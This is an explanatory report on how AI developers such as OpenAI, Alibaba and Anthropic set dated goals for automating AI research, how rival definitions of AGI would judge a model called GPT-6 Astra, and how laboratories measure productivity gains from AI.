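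Undated stages are still useful because they show outsiders what the developer thinks has to happen first, but nobody can say exactly when one stage ends and the next begins. In September 2026 Alibaba announced progress in recursive self-improvement. Its Qwen3.8-Max model had run for a month without human help, designing training pipelines, checking data and diagnosing errors over 33 cycles, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). The updated model's score from the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. Wu now presents this kind of self-improvement as the specific path to superintelligence, according to 李's *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (2026) in the Chinese outlet DoNews.

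Alibaba could call Qwen's work the beginning of its third stage or the end of its second without contradicting anything it said in 2025. Wu's original description of the third stage included AI that optimises its own data pipelines, which resembles what Qwen did. But Wu also said the stage required direct access to raw data from the physical world, and described the result as intelligence beyond human ability. It also isn't clear how much the 33 cycles contributed to the five-point gain, which came from a combination of methods.

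### How a goal steers the work

Pachocki sets OpenAI's long-term research goals. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that the company calls building an automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, because the goal draws together separate work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Such a goal helps managers choose between projects. For example, better memory for long tasks would help an automated researcher more than a nicer voice for ChatGPT.

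The intern and the researcher differ most obviously in the length of their tasks. Pachocki told Heaven that an intern is a system to which someone can delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". The 2028 researcher would consist of many agents and handle problems too large or complex for people. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Jeremy Kahn, Fortune, 2026) reports that the researcher would also be able to set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

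Neither system has to resemble a person. At the 2025 livestream, Pachocki said the automated researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. He also doesn't expect AI to be as smart as people in every way by 2028, and told Heaven that it could transform research even if it isn't.

Going from a few days' work to a whole research project may be harder than it sounds. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection with OpenAI, warned Heaven that errors compound when an AI carries out many tasks in a row. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes will finish a ten-step job correctly about 60% of the time, but a hundred-step job less than 1% of the time. Real agents can check and correct their work, so they should do better, but a good intern still won't necessarily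 become a good researcher just by running for longer.

Computing power is the main resource a laboratory divides among its goals. The Information reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, expects the company's researchers to spend as much on Codex, its coding agent, as the company spends on hiring researchers. That would be a large investment in OpenAI's stated goal of building an automated researcher, although researchers also use Codex for work that has little to do with that goal.

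Researchers can redirect this computing power quickly, as OpenAI did in August 2026. It had early evidence that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it restricted where staff could run the model. In the week after the restriction, OpenAI's use of chips for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of these chips.

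The chips therefore stayed busy, but the work towards 2028 may still have slowed. Experiments on a weaker model may teach researchers less about the system they want to build. A record of which chips were in use can't show whether the work slowed, and the same problem would arise with any safety rule that applied to one model at a time.

OpenAI has not changed the March 2028 date since announcing it, but it has described the goal in noticeably different ways:

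- In October 2025 it was a "true automated AI researcher", which The Decoder took to mean a fully autonomous system that could run its own research projects.
- In March 2026 Heaven described a system for problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, and even in business and policy.
- In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote only that AI systems, working in tandem with people, might by then be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research.
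- In September 2026 OpenAI aimed for a researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

Suppose that in March 2028 AI systems do half of OpenAI's research, while people choose the questions and correct the agents every day. That would satisfy the June wording and probably the September one, but not the October version, at least as The Decoder understood it. The change may be justified, since OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and a supervised system seems wiser than an unsupervised one. OpenAI also made the change publicly and before the deadline, but it never said that it was revising the goal, so readers have to compare the texts to notice.

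Safety could also affect the date. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until shared safety standards were in place. OpenAI has said that it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system sufficiently safe. If it did so and finished the researcher in 2029, it would miss its milestone, though most people would probably think it had done the right thing. A developer could avoid this conflict by saying in advance which conditions would move the date.

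### What happens when a developer names a date

Sociologists have studied promises about technology for several decades. Harro van Lente argued in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, that a promise can turn into a requirement once other people accept it. Engineers say something is possible, funders and partners plan around it, and the engineers then have to deliver. In a 2006 review of this research, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Mads Borup and colleagues described expectations as "performative", meaning that expectations help create the future they describe by attracting money and allies and by influencing what people work on. Expectations can also lead to disappointment, especially as people far from the laboratory may hear about the promise but not the doubts.

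The best-known forecast that helped to fulfil itself comes from the semiconductor industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling roughly every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast for the following years to a doubling every two years. At first this was just an extrapolation, but from the early 1990s the American industry turned the trend into a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade and ran until 2016.

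The roadmap worked because no company could make a better chip alone. A chipmaker planning smaller circuits needed new lithography machines (which print the circuits), new chemicals and new test equipment from different suppliers at about the same time. Timing mattered to the suppliers because they would have had no customers if they finished three years early and would have lost customers if they finished late. The roadmap set out what size of circuit everyone should prepare for and in which year. It also marked in red the requirements that nobody yet had a workable way to meet, so that researchers knew where to concentrate.

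Companies then started trying to beat the schedule. The 1994 edition forecast circuits with 180-nanometre features for 2001, and the 1997 edition moved the date up to 1999, which is when they arrived. This is fairly good evidence that people were treating the roadmap as more than a neutral prediction, though nobody can know how fast the industry would have moved without it. Planning for the same number also didn't let the industry overcome physical limits. The 2001 edition forecast processors running at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but heat kept ordinary processors below half that speed.

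AI developers' roadmaps have some of the same effects. The Decoder reports that OpenAI announced its research dates in the same presentation as about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments, with partners that included Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank. The prospect of an automated researcher gives those partners a reason to build data centres, which in turn make such a researcher more likely. Rivals respond too. The Information reports that many researchers believe the first laboratory to achieve recursive self-improvement will pull so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. A company that believes this has a strong reason to hurry when a competitor names 2028, even if that date is too optimistic.

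But an AI developer's roadmap lacks most of what made the chip roadmap useful for planning. Hundreds of engineers from competing companies together wrote and regularly revised the chip roadmap, which contained tables of numbers for each year. OpenAI's has two dates and a few sentences. A power company can infer from it that OpenAI will want a lot of electricity, but it doesn't have enough detail for an alignment researcher to work out which problem needs a solution by the middle of 2027.

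Critics explain the dates more simply, as a way to help companies raise money and hire people. The timing gives them some support. Shah (2025) noted in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* that the dates OpenAI gave in October 2025 coincided with a restructuring that opened up new ways to raise capital. Alibaba's shares rose around the time of Wu's speech on superintelligence. Introducing Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote that Wu seemed sincere, but that the company's leaders had "every financial incentive" to promote the story. A date probably helps with recruitment as well, because ambitious researchers have reasons to prefer a laboratory that seems to be about to do something historic.

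Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because the large developers are raising money much of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its account of self-improvement, which had "20XX?" in place of a date. If a dated target and an undated warning can both look like fundraising, fundraising doesn't explain why OpenAI named a date. Wu's stages had no dates either, and investors seem to have liked them.

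Naming a date is riskier than stating a vague ambition because people can see when the date has passed. OpenAI gave itself only eleven months to build the intern. If it had wanted only publicity, it could have announced just the 2028 goal and had more than two years before anyone checked. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the intern goal, and journalists immediately went back to what it had promised. They could not have checked Google DeepMind's progress on its "ambitious Gemini roadmap" in the same way.

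The risk is smaller if the developer also decides what counts as success. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. That is a fair objection to how the company handled the milestone, but not a good argument against naming dates. Investors and recruits will hear optimistic stories about AI either way, and when a story has a date, they can at least ask for results. For the 2028 goal, OpenAI still has time to choose one of its descriptions of the researcher and let someone else do the grading.

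## How can "general intelligence" be turned into a test?

In 2025 Altman preferred building an automated researcher to settling on a definition of AGI, but several groups have tried to define AGI precisely enough to test for it. They started from the loose idea of a machine that could do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, described such a machine and suggested the term in 2001. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that Legg's description leaves open which tasks and which people. Anyone writing a test must also decide what to do about a system that is very good at some tasks and very bad at others, as current AI tends to be.

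### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems by performance and generality. Performance means how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Generality means the range of tasks on which the system performs that well. They classify each system as either narrow or general, and a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

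| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

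Morris and colleagues assign a general system to a level if it reaches that level on "most" cognitive tasks, but they define "most" inconsistently. In one passage, a system qualifies if it passes the majority of a suitable benchmark. In another, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage" but decline to set it. An AI that matches the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks would be a Competent AGI by the first standard and probably still an Emerging AGI by the second. They leave the choice of tasks to a future benchmark.

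The levels do settle some other arguments. They rate a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone has deployed it, so an AI that could do a doctor's job would get credit even if the law barred it from hospitals. Physical skills add to a system's generality but aren't required. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, since people may choose to keep a very capable system under close control.

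Even researchers who study AGI can misread the scheme. In 2023 the best language models received two ratings, Competent narrow AI for tasks such as short essays and Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mentions only the first rating and reports that the models reached no level of genuine AGI. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality itself. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the original scheme made generality a yes-or-no property and proposed five degrees instead. This seems an improvement, because a system that handles law and medicine but not engineering is hard to call either narrow or general.

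### A profile instead of a grade

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Legg and Morris proposed a more detailed test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

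Evaluators would first give the system a range of private tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of those people the system beat on each faculty. The result is ten percentiles with margins of error, which the team does not add up. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though the team would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

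The new comparison group is easier to beat than the one used in 2023. An AI that read X-rays slightly worse than the median radiologist would fall short of Competent on that task under the 2023 scheme, but would easily beat the median adult with a secondary education. The new tasks are meant to isolate basic faculties, not professional skills, so the difference may matter less in practice. Still, "better than the median person" means different things in the two schemes, although they share a developer and some authors.

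Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, which would provide an outside check that most AGI claims lack. But they illustrate their profiles only with hypothetical systems, because too few suitable tests exist. The gaps are largest for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google has announced a public competition to build the missing tests, described in its post about the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

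### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure AGI numerically, and it is independent of the large developers. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of results on human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

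| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
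| Long-term memory storage | Recall a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The totals depend heavily on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74. If the total were the score of the weakest ability, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

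A single total score is more informative for people than for AI systems, because people's results on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Someone who has mastered calculus can usually remember a film from last weekend, whereas GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for remembering.

However, the weights don't affect the verdict, because a system needs full marks for every ability to reach 100. A single serious weakness rules it out. The standard is strict, with example questions on calculus, the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree, so many well-educated adults would probably fall short.

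Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone may grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but two careful graders could give the same system different scores. Scores for newer models have been slow to appear. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) took its scores for a frontier model from their table.

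### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has used a much simpler scale. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five stages of progress:

1. **Chatbots**, which can hold a conversation.
2. **Reasoners**, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. **Agents**, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. **Innovators**, which can help with invention.
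5. **Organisations**, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. The stages are easy to remember and give some indication of what the company expected to build next, but they have no scoring rule. The list doesn't specify how often an agent must succeed, or whether one useful idea makes an AI an innovator. It also depends on abilities arriving in order, while a real system might help prove a new theorem before it can reliably manage someone's expenses.

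### When the definition carried money

For several years, a definition of AGI also affected who could sell OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this history through OpenAI's own announcements. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition would have been difficult to apply in a commercial dispute.

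In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had instead defined AGI in terms of profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. A generally intelligent system could also earn very little if several companies sold similar ones cheaply. The $100 billion figure makes more sense as a contract term, because it tied the end of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's capacity to pay its investors. But the term required only the "ability" to generate that sum, so the two companies could still have argued over a forecast.

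In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and it would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Revenue sharing would also continue until verification, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, so it was sensible to add an outside judge. The announcement didn't specify what definition of AGI the panel would apply.

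The panel apparently never had a declaration to examine. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but in April they replaced the arrangement with one based on calendar dates. They did this even though they had more reason than most to make a definition work. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's revenue-share payments run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

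### "Welcome to the AGI era"

By September 2026, OpenAI could therefore talk about AGI without affecting its contract with Microsoft. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the written announcement of its new model, calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" but doesn't claim that it is AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

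*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Brockman gave a personal opinion, "I think we're there," and left readers to decide for themselves. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack reproduced by the technology writer Siegler. A concept like that would be difficult to test. Gizmodo described OpenAI as "not quite declaring AGI", which seems about right.

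Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less cautious. On 6 September he posted, "AGI has arrived." He had also said so in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked how soon an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and added that Fridman "didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). Because the company would not have to keep its value, an AI could pass this test with one lucky product and a brief stock-market bubble.

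Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies and a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, responded to the September post by saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, since he credited Astra's training to 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. That is a reason to want evidence from someone else, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

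The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle benchmark Astra had nearly completed, declined to call the model AGI. The foundation defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was not yet sufficient, according to The Next Web (2026).

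*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, took the opposite view. Forrester had published its criteria in August 2025, so it can't have written them to suit Astra. Its first stage, "competent" AGI, requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision, carry out related tasks over days and notice gaps in its own knowledge. Forrester accused critics, including Marcus, of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. That criticism is fair when people change their tests after each new model, but a system that needs close supervision in a specific domain falls some way short of what most people mean by general intelligence.

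### One model, seven verdicts

Astra is a good case for comparing the definitions because OpenAI published many results for it. In the table, the verdicts from Brockman and Forrester are their own. The other verdicts come from applying each definition to the published evidence.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | At least Emerging; Competent is arguable | Which tasks are on the list, and how many count as "most" |
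| DeepMind's 2026 framework | None yet | Missing tests, and no total score |
| OpenAI's five stages | Agent, and arguably innovator | A few impressive results may be enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not AGI | The weakest ability |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown, and probably not AGI | Performance across most paid work |
| "Generally smarter than humans", another OpenAI wording | AGI, in Brockman's opinion | The speaker's judgement |
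| Forrester | AGI, at the lowest of four stages | A low first threshold |

Long-term memory is the main obstacle under the Hendrycks definition. Astra is much better than GPT-5 at some tasks where GPT-5 lost points, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen. But if Astra still got zero for storing new memories, it would score 90 and fail even with full marks for everything else. Forrester observes that what Astra learned while solving ARC's puzzles is lost when the run ends.

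OpenAI partly addresses this in Codex, its coding agent, where Astra can keep notes during a long job and search through earlier parts of it. Whether these notes count as memory depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", and want to test the underlying ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so the notes would count. They admit this is a little like saying that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. The choice can greatly affect scores. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it ran with OpenAI's own system for managing context.

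Judging Astra by economic value leads to a different verdict. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best of 240. That is good evidence for OpenAI's fourth stage, but it counts for little under the Charter because few people prove theorems for a living. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double the 18.1% of OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, so the result doesn't show that Astra outperforms people at most jobs. If the Charter's "work" includes nursing and bricklaying, Astra is much further from meeting the definition.

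The Levels of AGI have no explicit weights, but the choice of tasks would still make some abilities count more than others. Astra would probably rate as Competent or better on a benchmark made up mostly of mathematics and programming. It might not if the benchmark tested whether it could adapt to a colleague's preferences over several months, since Forrester says today's models don't do this.

### Is there a threshold at all?

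Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the moment when AI becomes AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that set very different standards. One, from Marcus, requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence. Another requires an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. An AI could meet the first many years before the second, so even people who agree about what AI can do may disagree about when AGI arrives. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman said in September 2026 that he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces.

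Graded scales partly address this objection. Morris and colleagues wanted to describe a path rather than a single endpoint, and their levels can accommodate rival definitions. They match the definition in OpenAI's Charter to Virtuoso AGI, at the 99th percentile, and many other definitions to Competent AGI, at the 50th. Two people who disagree about whether a system is "AGI" may still agree on its level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses ways of settling AGI claims, finds that a multi-level scale also makes it harder to move the goalposts. But it notes that Google DeepMind has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, leaving the company with considerable influence over how people judge its own products.

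Grading also doesn't remove the need for thresholds. People can argue about each boundary between five levels just as they argue about AGI. A ten-part profile avoids forcing a mixed set of abilities into one rank, but readers can't tell from it whether a developer that promised "AGI by 2030" kept its word.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus further object, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that people confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. This objection applies to graded scales too. Burnell and colleagues agree that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system in the job it is meant to do. Better tests would narrow the gap between scores and flexibility but not close it, because any test covers only a sample of tasks and general intelligence is partly the ability to handle tasks outside that sample.

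A developer can still make a checkable promise without settling what AGI is. It could adopt the ten faculties, publish the rules for choosing the tasks, name an outside auditor and commit to building a system that beats the median adult on every faculty by the end of 2030. People would have little trouble agreeing on whether the developer had built such a system, even though many would deny that it was generally intelligent.

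## How do developers measure their own progress?

Most figures on the automation of AI research come from developers, because outsiders can't see how a laboratory's researchers spend their days. People usually want to know the uplift, which is how much faster or better researchers work with an AI system than without it, or than with an older one. Nobody can observe this directly, so developers track inputs, such as the number of agents in use and the money spent on them; the research process, such as the hours staff think they save; and outputs, including code, finished experiments and better models.

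In June 2026, Anthropic published several kinds of measures in its account of how close AI is to building itself. The most striking was that its typical engineer added eight times as much finished code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic doesn't claim that its research became eight times faster, and the real gain is probably much smaller.

### Inputs: spending, staff and use

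Computing bills and usage logs are easy to collect because companies keep them anyway. Chan and colleagues propose tracking computing as a share of all research spending, which should rise as machines take over people's work. But that share would also rise if the company simply trained a larger model. Conversely, a new model that does the same work at half the price will reduce the bill without reducing automation.

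The number of researchers is just as ambiguous. A company that has automated much of its research might need fewer people, but Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable until automation is complete. The company might therefore hire more researchers while AI takes over most of what they used to do.

Another common measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the lines merged into production. Its leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the lines not credited to Claude. Before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

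That is a large change in who types the code, but it doesn't show who made the decisions. An engineer who plans a program in detail and has Claude write it gets the same score as one who accepts whatever Claude suggests.

### Process: time saved and staff surveys

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so although the reduction in errors is valuable, the fixes didn't save anyone four years of work.

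METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, separates uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work. These can differ greatly when people change what they do. Suppose an agent lets a researcher finish a 40-hour job in one hour. If the job was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the researcher would never have done it by hand, and the real gain is one hour instead of 39. The same problem affects estimates from records of people's work with agents. METR's *Notes* include an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff, but METR used it only to estimate an upper bound on the productivity gain.

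Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at the work its staff give it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A user who misses a mistake won't correct it, and a judge from the same family of models might miss it too. The tasks also change from month to month. If staff give Claude harder problems as it improves, the rise understates its progress, but if they have learned to write better instructions, part of the rise comes from those instructions.

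A simpler method is to ask people how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which sensibly excluded work that people do only because AI makes it easy. But it also required people to imagine working without AI, and some could barely remember doing so. One Anthropic employee said it had been about five months since they last wrote any code themselves.

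Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than the poll suggested. In May, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median self-reported change in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR still warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's staff exaggerated. But a claim such as "AI makes our researchers four times as productive" is hard to interpret without the exact question.

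### Outputs: code, experiments and models

Anthropic measures its eightfold increase in code against 2021–2025 near the start of its account and against 2024 later on. These can't both be exactly right, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and make the multiple smaller. The difference is probably too small to change the overall picture, but a milestone such as "ten times our 2025 output" would need more precise wording.

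Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and ignores quality. The company also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. Counting merged code is at least better than counting everything an agent produces, because METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

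How well the amount of merged code measures progress depends on how carefully people review it, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. If overworked human reviewers became less strict, the amount of merged code would rise even if agents hadn't improved.

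Experiments are closer to what a research laboratory is trying to produce. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up the same code for training a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is good evidence of progress between models, because they all start from the same code. But Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean its real training runs will become 52 times faster.

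Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents made somewhat less progress on the problem than their score suggests.

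Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model in November 2025. But on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

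The second result matters because researchers presumably don't spend most of their time on detours. If one decision in ten resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the model's suggestion would be the better one about 24% of the time. It might still give useful advice, especially if researchers can recognise its good suggestions, but it wouldn't be ready to run the project.

Better models are an AI laboratory's final output, and the hardest output to credit to automation. A new model may be better because AI agents did good research, because people did, or because the company bought more chips. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a fixed score. If it takes half as much as last year, efficiency has doubled. This measure removes some of the effect of larger budgets, but it doesn't separate the agents' ideas from the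 researchers'.

The scores may also become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI is still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. A developer that measures its progress mainly with tasks a computer can check will therefore tend to overestimate how much of its research AI can do.

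### From eight times the code to faster research

Suppose a research project takes 16 weeks, with eight spent on coding and eight on everything else, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the coding takes one week and the project takes nine, so the researcher is about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, the other eight weeks would remain, so faster coding alone could at most double the project's speed.

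In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes this many times faster:

> 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole project when only part of the work gets faster. If coding is half the work (*p* = 0.5) and becomes eight times faster (*s* = 8), the whole project becomes 1.78 times faster. The limit, however fast coding becomes, is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2. The share of the work that speeds up often matters more than how much faster it gets. If coding were 80% of the work, the same eightfold speedup would make the project 3.3 times faster, with a limit of five.

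The formula assumes that researchers do the same work as before, in the same proportions. A laboratory that worked this way would produce more code only by finishing more projects, so its code output could at most double, but Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. Either much of the extra code contributes little to research, or researchers are using it to replace some of their other work. For example, a researcher who can't tell which of five ideas is best could spend a week thinking, or now have an agent program all five and see which one works.

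Thomas Kwa (2026), in an analysis published by METR, used standard economic models that allow for this kind of replacement. In the simplest, called Cobb-Douglas, suppose coding took up a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and code output has since grown by a factor of *M* while everything else has stayed the same. Research output has then grown by a factor of *M* to the power *β*. With *β* = 0.5 and *M* = 8, that factor is about 2.8, which is far below eight but well above what the bottleneck formula allows.

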